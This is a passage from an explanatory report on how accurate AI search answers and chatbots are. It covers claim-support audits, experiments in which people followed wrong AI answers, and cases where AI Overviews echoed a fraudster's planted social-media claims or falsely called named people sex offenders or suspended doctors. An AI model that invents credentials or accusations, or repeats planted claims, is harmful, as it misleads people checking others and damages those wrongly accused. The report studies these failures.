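In the health audit, Overviews with better support were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria, and those with no links scored about as well as the rest. This gives no reason to treat an unsupported claim as a probable error. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from what it learned in training, or that the software may find matching links after the answer is written. A supported claim can also be false, because its source may be wrong or may itself be machine-written. In an audit that *User First Intelligence* (2026)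 cites, an AI-text detector classified about 16% of the sources behind four chatbots' answers as AI-generated.

### Why the three support rates differ

| Audit | Questions | What counted as one claim | What the grader read | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | A single fact | Full text of every page the overview cited | 89% |
| Oumi | SimpleQA | A sentence | Only the passages that the links pointed to, with page titles and addresses | 67% |
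| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | A longer statement | The pages attached to that statement | 57%, after correction |

Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers defined and checked a claim, rather than from the subject of the questions. In the audit of trending searches, health had the highest support of any topic, at 95%, although only 74 overviews were about health. The health audit's questions were longer and more complex, averaging 44 words, but complexity made only a modest difference. The uncorrected rate fell from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the hardest, and repeating the analysis on shorter questions didn't change the main conclusions.

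The length of a claim matters because a sentence that states three facts fails if any one of them lacks support. If 11% of single facts are unsupported, and each fails independently, then 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%, of three-fact sentences will fail. That is close to the 33% that Oumi found. The health audit's statements were longer still. Its overviews averaged 283 words and about seven statements, or about 40 words per statement.

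The graders also read different amounts of text. A grader given the full text of all eight or so cited pages has more chances to find a supporting sentence than one given only the highlighted passages, which will miss support that appears a paragraph later. A grader given the pages attached to one statement falls somewhere in between. The health audit's measure is the most realistic for someone who clicks the link beside a sentence and reads that page. Xu and colleagues' measure is better for judging whether the system added material that none of its cited pages contained.

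All three audits used AI models as graders, and the models made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample of 100 health statements, people judged 67 to be supported, while HallOumi judged 54 to be supported. Oumi used a newer, unreleased version of its model and describes a check on only 25 accurate overviews, in which the model made few errors. Grok's verdicts matched people's on 98 of 100 claims. Checks this small can reveal a very inaccurate grader, but they can't settle a difference of a few percentage points.

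### From claims to whole answers

Even when few claims lack support, a large share of answers can contain at least one that does. Suppose again that each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with seven claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. So "11% of claims" and "more than half of answers" can both be true of the same system. The result happens to equal Oumi's figure for correct answers without full support, but that is a coincidence, since a third of the claims in Oumi's audit were unsupported, not 11%.

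Claims in the same answer tend to be supported or unsupported together. The overviews that Xu and colleagues examined had about 13 claims each on average. If the claims were independent, 78% of overviews would have had at least one unsupported claim, but the actual share was 58%. One reason is that overviews varied greatly in length, up to 64 claims, and short ones are more likely to have every claim supported. Unsupported claims were also concentrated in certain answers, such as weather forecasts, and 64 overviews had no supported claims.

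The same arithmetic applies to false claims. If an answer about an election makes ten factual claims, and each has a 4.4% chance of being wrong, about 36% of such answers will contain at least one error. That would match the NewsBench result even though more than 95% of the individual claims were right.

The length of the overviews may also help to explain why accuracy rose while support from sources fell when Google changed models. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2, more of them would contain an unsupported claim even if each claim was as well supported as before. Oumi suggests a different explanation, that newer models, which reason before answering, may add more unsupported material.

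The relevant error rate depends on how the reader uses the answer. A patient who wants only the name of a medical school should care about the error rate for that one claim, but someone who pastes the whole answer into a report risks repeating an error in any of its claims.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The Times article also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, and many other outlets repeated the figure. It rests on Google's statement that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

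5 trillion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but only 13.7% did in the audit of trending searches. Multiplying by that share lowers the estimate to about 7 million an hour.

Both numbers are estimates, based on rates that may not hold for ordinary searches. The 9% error rate comes from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and nobody has shown that it holds for the searches that trigger overviews in ordinary use. Many real searches are for a shop, a football score or a website's login page. The 13.7% comes from searches that were trending in the United States, half of which were about sport. Overviews appeared much more often when people typed a question, on 64.7% of such searches, and on 96% of the questions in the health audit. If 64.7% applied to all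 searches, the estimate would be 33 million.

Properly measuring how often overviews are wrong would require a random sample of actual searches, a record of which ones displayed an overview, and people to check the facts in each overview. Outside researchers don't have access to the Google logs needed for this. Even with the logs, the count would include wrong answers that users never read, because some users scroll past the overview and Google hides part of a long one until the user clicks to expand it.

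### Would ordinary search results do any better?

To judge whether AI answers with a 9% error rate have made things worse, we would need to know how often people came away from ordinary search results with false beliefs. That is hard to measure because a list of links has no single answer to mark right or wrong.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tried to compare six chatbots with four search engines by asking them about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread. They asked two questions about each story. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

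In an NPR test of how chatbots and search engines handle foreign propaganda, the chatbots failed to challenge a false story in 12 of 180 answers, or 7% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Ordinary search results failed on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%. The AI summaries above those results failed more often than the links did overall. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed.

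These rates are not quite comparable. NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story. A page with one accurate article below several false ones passed, even though many readers would never have reached the accurate one. This lenient standard makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more impressive, but it may make the comparison with AI summaries unfair.

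Google objected that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. Some answers did mix good and bad information. When asked about the false story that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer did not mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

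Whether overviews cite better sources than ordinary search results depends on how many of those results are compared. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using existing credibility ratings. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. Half of those first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the overviews' links. But when only the top result for each search was compared, it scored 0.78 and the overview's sources 0.74, so people who mostly click the first link or two would have seen slightly more credible sites without the overview. In the health audit, the pages that overviews cited also scored a little lower than the top five results on four of six quality criteria.

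Good sources don't necessarily lead to correct beliefs, however. A reader can misunderstand a reliable page, and an AI answer can summarise a mediocre one correctly. A fair comparison would have to test what people believe after searching. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either Google's normal results page or the same page without the AI overview for a random sample of real questions, then check their answers against a first-hand source, such as an official register.

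They would also need to count the people who gave up without finding an answer. With only links, some patients might never find out where Dr Marsh trained. An AI answer would give more of them the name of a medical school, but sometimes the wrong one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for a patient to believe the wrong answer than to know they haven't found one.

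## Do people check AI answers, and do they notice the false ones?

A patient who reads the wrong medical school for their doctor in an AI answer can often find the right one in a minute or two by searching the official register. Few people seem to check this way, but researchers can see only part of what readers do. Browsing records show which pages people open but not what they believe. Surveys cover habits, but people can't report errors they missed. Experiments that plant wrong answers show directly how many people catch them, though usually in artificial tasks with little at stake.

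### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after one without (16%).

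Pew had to infer these clicks from a list of the web addresses each person visited. In April, its researchers ran the same searches again to see what Google displayed. They counted a click when the next address a person visited matched a link on the first page of results or one of the first three links in the summary. They would have missed clicks on a fourth or later link in the summary, or on a link that had disappeared by April.

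The pages with and without summaries also came from different kinds of search. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Many very short searches are meant to reach a particular website, and those tend to end in a click whatever else is on the page. So the summaries may not account for the whole difference between the 8% and 15% click rates.

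Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension and kept it for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, and for another it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one. A third group got AI Mode for every search, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

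About 42% of searches triggered an AI overview. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overview had been deleted. Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a later account of the experiment, reports a reduction of 39.8%.

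The two studies differ on how often people click at all. With an overview on the page, 28% of searches in the experiment led to an outside website, compared with about 9% of visits in Pew's data. The gap is proportionally similar for pages without an overview (50% against 15%), so it probably has more to do with how the researchers counted than with AI. The experiment's extension recorded clicks directly, though only on desktop computers. Pew's 1% is good evidence that people rarely open the links in a summary, but the figure may be too low.

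A missing click doesn't prove that someone believed the answer. They may have scrolled past it, distrusted it or already known the answer. A patient who reads that Dr Helen Marsh trained in Edinburgh might close the browser and phone the hospital to check. Even without an overview, more than half of the searches in the experiment ended without a click. In some cases, this was probably because the short extracts under the links were enough.

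A click also doesn't prove that someone checked the answer. People open pages to buy things, watch videos or read more about a subject. The people who lost their overviews clicked more because they still needed an answer, which doesn't make them more careful readers. The click data can put a rough upper limit on one kind of checking, since on 72% of searches with an overview, nobody went from the results page to a source that could have contradicted it.

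### What people say they do

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School. The survey asked employees who use AI how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Some 34% said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often. The widely repeated statistic that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking it combines the last two groups, so it includes people who did so only once.

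The same survey also covered five careful habits, such as verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it and considering the tool's limitations. On average, 48% of employees said they followed these habits most of the time or always, and 5% said they never did. These answers are compatible with the earlier ones, since many people check most of what they use at work and skip the rest. The researchers warn that employees may have understated their careless use of AI, even though the survey was anonymous.

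Another survey found less checking. EY (2025), the accounting and consulting firm, questioned 15,060 people in 15 countries for its AI Sentiment Index. Fewer than a third said they regularly verify what AI produces, and only 27% did in Germany, according to Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Even fewer edit the output, 19% worldwide and 14% in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output*. EY surveyed the general public, whereas the Melbourne figures cover people using AI at work, where a mistake might embarrass them in front of a manager. Neither survey was specifically about search.

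People can leave AI answers unchecked even when they trust AI only moderately. Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information online, and the average was about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet these same participants clicked much less when an overview was present.

Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to catching false answers. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 82% knew that chatbots make things up and 68% said it had happened to them. About half said that hallucinations had not changed their trust. The researchers recruited partly through their own university and LinkedIn, so the general public is probably less well informed.

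Of the participants who had come across a fabrication, 58% said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. Readers can catch answers that contradict themselves or common sense this way, but they would miss a wrong medical school in a well-written biography. One participant acknowledged this problem: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

### What happens when researchers plant a wrong answer

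Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and choose the SUV with more cargo space for its length from each of five pairs. Of these, 39 used an ordinary search engine and 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that wrote answers without links.

On the first four pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with the search engine and 95% of the time with the AI tool. The AI tool was also faster, at 1.6 minutes per pair compared with 3.4 for the search engine. The fifth pair was chosen to test a model error. It included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give that car's cargo space with the rear seats up when the task called for seats folded down. On this pair, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

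Even the 47% overstates how well people did. The tool gave the right figure to people who happened to phrase their question differently, and all of them chose correctly. The other 27 people were given a wrong figure and all chose the wrong car. None of them asked about the figure again, although it was strangely small for a large SUV. Afterwards, users of the AI tool rated its results as no less reliable than the search engine's users rated theirs.

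One reason for caution is that everyone received the same $4 whether they chose well or badly, so another search would have taken time without earning them more. Someone spending their own money on a car might make more effort.

In the SUV task, people had to find a fact they didn't know. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) instead used puzzles that people can solve themselves if they stop to think. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

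The first of their three experiments had 359 participants. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They chose to consult it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of these people would have chosen the tempting answer on their own. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

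A third set of experiments is closer to an ordinary search for an obscure fact. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

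In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a later experiment with 812 people, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as Google displays an overview. When no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

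| Experiment | Task | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Confidence without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, 90 people | Comparing SUVs | 92–93% | 95% | 47%, or none of those who saw the error | Not measured |
| Shaw and Nave, 359 people | Puzzles | 46% | 71% | 32% | 65 and 77 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, 812 people | Details in films | 28% | Not tested | 10% | 30 and 76 |

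The loss of "I don't know" matters because people look further when they don't have an answer. A patient who finds nothing about Dr Marsh's degree may ring the hospital or try the official register, but one who reads that it is from Edinburgh may think there is nothing left to look up.

These percentages don't measure how many errors readers miss in everyday searches, because the researchers chose tasks on which their AI would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got the film questions right, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. But the experiments test how people respond to a wrong answer, and a better model's errors may be no easier to spot.

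### Why the errors get through

Lack of knowledge could explain why people accepted false answers to the film questions, since most didn't know the colours they were asked about. It explains the puzzle results less well, because the questions contained everything needed to reject the chatbot's answer. Some people who could have solved the puzzles evidently didn't try once they had an answer. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to.

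Another explanation is that AI answers sound confident. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw says AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". A human adviser who hesitates gives the listener a reason to think again. The explanation is plausible, and Ryser and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted fluent, well-organised answers more, whether or not they were accurate. But none of the three sets of experiments compared a fluent wrong answer with a clumsy one, so we can't tell from them how much the tone contributes.

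Past reliability probably matters too. In the SUV task, people encountered the error after four pairs on which the tool had usually been right. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on a second experiment with 120 people. The tool was usually right about the first two pairs and often wrong about the third. Some participants saw labels on doubtful figures. Among those who saw no labels, only 26% chose correctly on the third pair.

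Nineteen people in that unlabelled group asked the tool for the full comparison on both the second and the third pair. Two of them asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and two did when it was wrong. The sample is small, but a few people seem to have checked out of habit, and nobody seems to have checked because of the error. Since no group saw the wrong answer first, we can't say whether the earlier correct answers had made people less careful.

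Better evidence suggests that people become more careful once they learn about errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, one group learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right and earned money for correct answers. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the group without feedback or payment. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

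Outside the laboratory, readers seldom get such feedback. Someone who believes a false date usually does not find out, and counts the answer as another the search engine got right. People who rely on their own experience will therefore tend to overestimate how accurate AI answers are, and more so when the errors are harder to notice.

Checking also takes time, and saving time was a large part of the AI tool's advantage in the SUV task. But time pressure doesn't fully explain why people don't check. Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 people in their second experiment only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline made people worse at solving puzzles alone. But those who consulted the chatbot mostly didn't check its answers even without a deadline, and they followed its wrong answers about as often without the deadline (75%) as with it (72%).

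### When it makes sense not to check

Checking every answer would be a waste of time. Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong (p), how likely the check is to reveal an error if there is one (d), how much the reader would lose by acting on the error (L), and how much the check costs (c). It is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI answer tells a traveller that a hotel has free parking, and the traveller will pay $20 to park if the answer is wrong. Checking the hotel's website takes a minute or two, which the traveller values at $1, and catches 80% of errors. If 9% of such answers are wrong, a check saves 0.09 × 0.8 × $20 = $1.44 on average, so it is worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 5%, a check saves only 80 cents on average, which is less than the traveller's time is worth.

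If a thousand travellers all reason this way, a 9% error rate gives 90 of them a wrong answer, of whom 72 discover the error by checking and 18 believe the answer. At a 5% error rate, nobody checks, so all 50 who get a wrong answer believe it, nearly three times as many as at the higher error rate.

The travellers are still better off. With checking, each one spent $1 on the check and lost another 36 cents on average to errors it missed. Without checking, the average loss is $1. Shaw and Nave similarly write that deferring to AI "is not inherently irrational", since the AI may be better at the task. People who check less as accuracy rises are therefore not always being lazy.

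The argument assumes that readers have a realistic idea of p, and many won't. Answers to easy and hard questions appear in the same box and the same style, so someone used to getting correct answers about capital cities may check too little when looking up a little-known doctor.

The stakes change the result even more. Suppose that choosing the wrong surgeon would cost a patient the equivalent of $5,000, and that checking the official register again costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. The check is then worth making if p is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000) = 0.025%, or one answer in 4,000. No plausible improvement in accuracy would justify skipping it, even if the patient ignores any harm to the doctor.

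None of these experiments followed the same people as the AI they used became more accurate, so we can't tell from them how quickly people would cut back on checking, or whether they would cut back too much.

### Do people check when it matters?

People become more careful when mistakes cost them money, though in the experiments they did not become careful enough. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment with 812 people, these incentives reduced the average number of requests for AI advice from 5.4 to 4.9 across six questions and raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. But participants with AI still declined to answer only 2% of the questions.

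Participants may have forgotten about the money, which the instructions mentioned only once. In the next experiment, with 843 people, the researchers reminded participants about it before every question. People with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2% without payments. People without AI who faced the same payments declined 41% of the time.

The payments and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles had a larger effect but left a similar gap. They raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. The same incentives raised accuracy to 64.2% on the one puzzle that participants had to solve without the chatbot, so motivated participants still did worse with a faulty chatbot than with none.

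We can't learn much about how someone chooses a surgeon from experiments with only a few cents at stake. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 11% of users volunteered that they adjust their trust to the importance of the question. One trusts ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would be acceptable but only "70-80%" when the answer has to be right. Another would never trust it on an important question in an unfamiliar field, but relies on it heavily for everyday purchases. These accounts are encouraging but self-reported, and the researchers did not observe the users checking anything.

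A reporter's experience shows how much work a serious check can take. In *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), a ProPublica article republished by Techdirt, Justin Elliott describes investigating a Texas businessman who had been struggling to finance a single oil refinery. Shortly before publication, Elliott and his colleagues looked up another company the man had set up, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website claimed more than 850 employees and oil storage at six sites worldwide. Elliott briefly panicked that they had missed a major business.

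Google's AI Overview seemed to confirm the company's claims about itself. When Elliott searched for an award mentioned on the company's website, the overview listed the company among the "recent notable recipients" and included praise for its rapid expansion. The overview appears to have repeated false claims from that website.

The reporters searched for the executives by name and found no trace of them. The links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. The company's Texas phone numbers were listed online under a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a gynaecologist's office. The reporters couldn't reach anyone on those numbers or on the ones for the Netherlands, Singapore and China. The website's code contained a leftover message inviting its creator to request a missing feature "in your next prompt", and the domain registration led to a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.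 The company legally existed, but everything on its website appeared to be fictional.

Elliott had strong reasons to be suspicious because he had spent weeks studying the owner's lawsuits, property records and company filings. The website also advertised jobs, and an applicant without that knowledge who looked the company up before replying would have found an impressive website and an AI Overview that agreed with it.

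## What happens when people use AI to check someone's credentials?

Like that job applicant, many people look up a stranger before trusting them. Patients look up surgeons, landlords look up tenants, and people who meet through dating apps look up each other. An AI answer can confirm a credential that the person doesn't have, which usually harms whoever asked. It can also wrongly link the person being checked to a scandal, and they may then lose work without ever learning why.

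### Why people are hard to look up

Most people leave few public records, and many share a name with someone else, so AI answers about them are prone to include invented details or facts about another person. These problems affect any obscure fact about a person, but credentials have others too.

One problem is that credentials lapse. Dr Helen Marsh, the invented cardiologist, might give up her licence in April, but old web pages would still list it. Her hospital might also leave her profile up for a year after she retires. Even an accurate AI summary of that profile will then describe her to a patient as a practising consultant.

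Much of the online information about an ordinary professional also comes from that professional. Marsh would have written her own LinkedIn profile, the biography on her clinic's website and the paragraph in the conference programme, and commercial directories would have copied from all of them. An AI answer with five links may therefore rest on one person's word. This is usually harmless, since most people describe their careers honestly, but a liar can publish false credentials in the same places.

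An answer that finds nothing, like AI Overview's about Yo-Yo Ma and the hall of fame, is also hard to interpret. If a patient gets a similar answer about a little-known surgeon, the surgeon may be a fraud, or the search may have missed a page. A colleague of the surgeon could probably tell which, but the person who needs to ask is the patient, who can't.

### When an AI answer backs up a false claim

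In August 2026 federal prosecutors in Oregon charged a 35-year-old man with wire fraud and conspiracy. They allege that he posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player or a wealthy property investor and persuaded women to put money into investments that did not exist. A second man, also charged, allegedly posed as his financial adviser. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon says the men took about $1.3 million and has identified 26 victims (*Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged With Defrauding Over Two Dozen*, 2026). A grand jury later indicted the first man for conspiracy, and he pleaded not guilty on 13 October, according to WRNO's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026). He has not been convicted, and his trial is due to begin on 15 December.

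Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women Into Thinking He*, quotes court documents in which investigators say that some victims grew suspicious of the man and searched for him online. According to the documents, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a genuine 49ers player because of his false posts on social media. He had presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an active but injured receiver, which would also have explained why nobody had seen him play.

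The AI answers repeated the man's false claim, so a link to the source would not have helped much. A woman who followed one to his profile would have found the same claim there, with photographs of him in team clothing.

He then allegedly used the answer as evidence. In a deleted Instagram post described by Dupré, he showed screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the 49ers. In a video described by the sports site Defector, he showed similar screenshots and said, "That's Google, that's not me, that's Google." The claim had started with him, but the screenshots made it seem to come from a company with no reason to lie.

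The AI's part in this is easy to overstate. The quoted passage uses the word "occasionally" and gives no count of the women who saw an AI answer or sent money after seeing one. Prosecutors date the scheme from February 2022, more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews, and describe many other deceptions, including fake account balances on a phone and three-way video calls with the supposed adviser. The scheme could evidently work without AI. The AI answers may have reassured some of the women who had begun to doubt him, when a correct answer would have been most useful.

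A better check was available, because Defector points out that the National Football League's rosters are public. The league and the team could also confirm the facts first-hand. Both told investigators that they had never employed him, according to an FBI affidavit cited in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026).

But the women had to believe more than the football story. Prosecutors allege that they sent money because they thought it would go into real investments, and a roster couldn't show whether that was true. In the United States, most people who give investment advice for a living must register with the federal securities regulator or a state, and anyone can search those records for free. Looking up the supposed adviser would have tested a claim much more directly related to the investments. The alleged losses average $50,000 per identified victim,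 so even a slight doubt would have justified a few minutes' search.

### When an AI answer accuses the wrong person

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI summary that described him as a sex offender. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the summary falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and internet luring and placed him on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac says he later learned that the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, which would mean the summary conflated the two men.

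The First Nation apologised publicly for acting on incorrect information, and MacIsaac says Google apologised too. He sued the company for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the case in July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

The organisers could not have checked the most alarming claim themselves, because Canada's national sex offender registry is open to police but not to the public. They could have read the news articles, which might have shown that the offender was someone else. But someone who has just read that a performer is dangerous has a strong reason to act quickly, and cancelling must have seemed the cautious choice.

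A British case is less well documented. Search Engine Land's *Doctor* reports that Ed Hope, a doctor with nearly 500,000 followers on YouTube, found an AI Overview stating that the medical council had suspended him in June 2025 for selling sick notes, the certificates that British employees give their employers when they are ill. Hope says he has had no complaints, investigations or sanctions in a ten-year career. The report reproduces the overview's text but otherwise relies largely on his account and screenshots.

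Hope's channel is called "Dr. Hope's Sick Notes", and he had not posted a video for months. Another doctor had been involved in a real scandal over sick notes. Hope thinks the system combined these facts and concluded that he had been suspended. That is a reasonable guess, though he can't see how the system reached its answer. If he is right, the overview conflated unrelated facts and also invented details, including a month, a motive and critics who accused him of profiting from people's health problems.

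When Search Engine Land's editor repeated the search, the accusation was gone. The new answer described Hope as an online creator, "possibly related to gaming or streaming", and suggested he might be a fictional character from a medical soap opera. This did him less harm, but a patient still would not have learned from it that he was a doctor in good standing. Anyone who had read the earlier answer and closed the page would not have seen the new one.

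Readers have less reason to check an accusation than a recommendation. Choosing a bad surgeon could seriously harm a patient, but a patient who wrongly rejects a good one loses almost nothing if another is available. Comparing the effort of a check with what the reader stands to lose, as in the previous section, will therefore often favour not checking. But that comparison leaves out the harm to the surgeon, whom many patients may wrongly reject in this way.

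The rejected person may have no chance to object. MacIsaac learned of the summary because the organisers confronted him with it, but a patient can pick another doctor without telling the first one why. Hope says he has no idea how long the overview about him was live or how many people believed it. The cases that reach the newspapers are probably those in which somebody spoke up, so they don't show how common false accusations are.

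### What tests of chatbots have found

In one of the earliest tests of this use, in late April 2023, Parikh, Oca and colleagues asked three chatbots to find specialists in eyelid surgery in the 20 largest American cities (*Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, 2024). They discarded about 20% of the 672 suggestions, mostly because the doctor worked in another city or did not seem to exist. A few of the doctors were dead or retired, and others had lost their licences.

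ChatGPT, which at the time answered from memory, did worst. The researchers had to discard 38.3% of its suggestions, compared with 15.7% for Google's Bard and only 4.6% for Microsoft's Bing, which searched the web. That looks like strong evidence for search. But Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, had tested the same three products less than three weeks earlier, asking for "four good ophthalmologists" in each city, and had found 67.5% of Bing's recommendations inaccurate. ChatGPT's rate was 73.8%. (For Bard the paper gives 62.5% in one place and 97.5% in another.)

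Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Oca and colleagues counted a doctor of the wrong specialty as an error, while Parikh and colleagues did not discard suggestions for that reason. But Bing put 36 of 80 doctors in the wrong place in the earlier test and only one of 173 in the later one. The earlier test required exactly four names per city, which may have led the chatbot to fill the list with whoever it could find, though neither study tested that explanation.

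The studies agree more closely on how many doctors were invented. Parikh and colleagues could not find 34 of 672 (5%), and Oca and colleagues could not find 14 of 240 (6%). So most of the bad recommendations were for real people with the wrong town or training. A patient who searched for one of these names would have found a real person, often a doctor, and might not have checked further.

The wording of the request also affected the results. After discarding the unusable suggestions, Parikh and colleagues looked up the training of the remaining 465 individual doctors. When they had asked for an "oculoplastic surgeon", the technical term, 75% of the doctors had oculoplastic training, compared with 47% when they had asked for "a doctor who does eyelid lifts", which is closer to what a patient might type. Many of the others were general plastic surgeons, who may be good at eyelid lifts, but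 some suggestions were dermatologists, and one was an interventional cardiologist.

The researchers then asked each chatbot why it had recommended these surgeons. ChatGPT cited credentials and experience, among other things, and Bard cited certification by the American Board of Ophthalmology. A chatbot writes its reasons the same way it writes the names, so an explanation that mentions certification is no evidence that the system checked the surgeon's certification, though a patient might well find it reassuring.

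These products and their error rates are now several generations out of date. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked more recent models for his own biography, which he could check completely. He ran the test between April 2025 and February 2026 and marked the replies himself. He describes it as covering 29 models, though his full table lists 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, and the other 20 made between one and at least ten.

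Many of the errors were about credentials. Monperrus took his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but some models named Lille or Bordeaux instead, or gave the year as 2007 or 2009. Others invented research posts at McGill in Canada and Gothenburg in Sweden. Three falsely called him a laureate of the European Research Council. An employer would have had little reason to doubt any of these biographies, because the wrong universities were real and a French researcher could easily have studied at Lille or Bordeaux.

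Newer models did not always make fewer errors. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made none, but GPT-5.1, which came between them, made two. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. Each model gave only one reply, so differences this small could easily be luck. Length probably matters too. The longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest and had the most errors, while the shortest had none.

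Monperrus argues that he makes a representative subject because he is not widely known. In some ways he is an easy one, since he publishes a lot of research, and a nurse or an electrician would have left far less text for the models to learn from. He also knows of nobody else with his name, so the models had little opportunity to confuse him with someone else. However, he used the models through their programming interfaces rather than the public apps, and a chatbot that searched the web might have found his CV. The results are good evidence that recent models could still invent degrees and awards for a real person, but they don't show how often current products do so.

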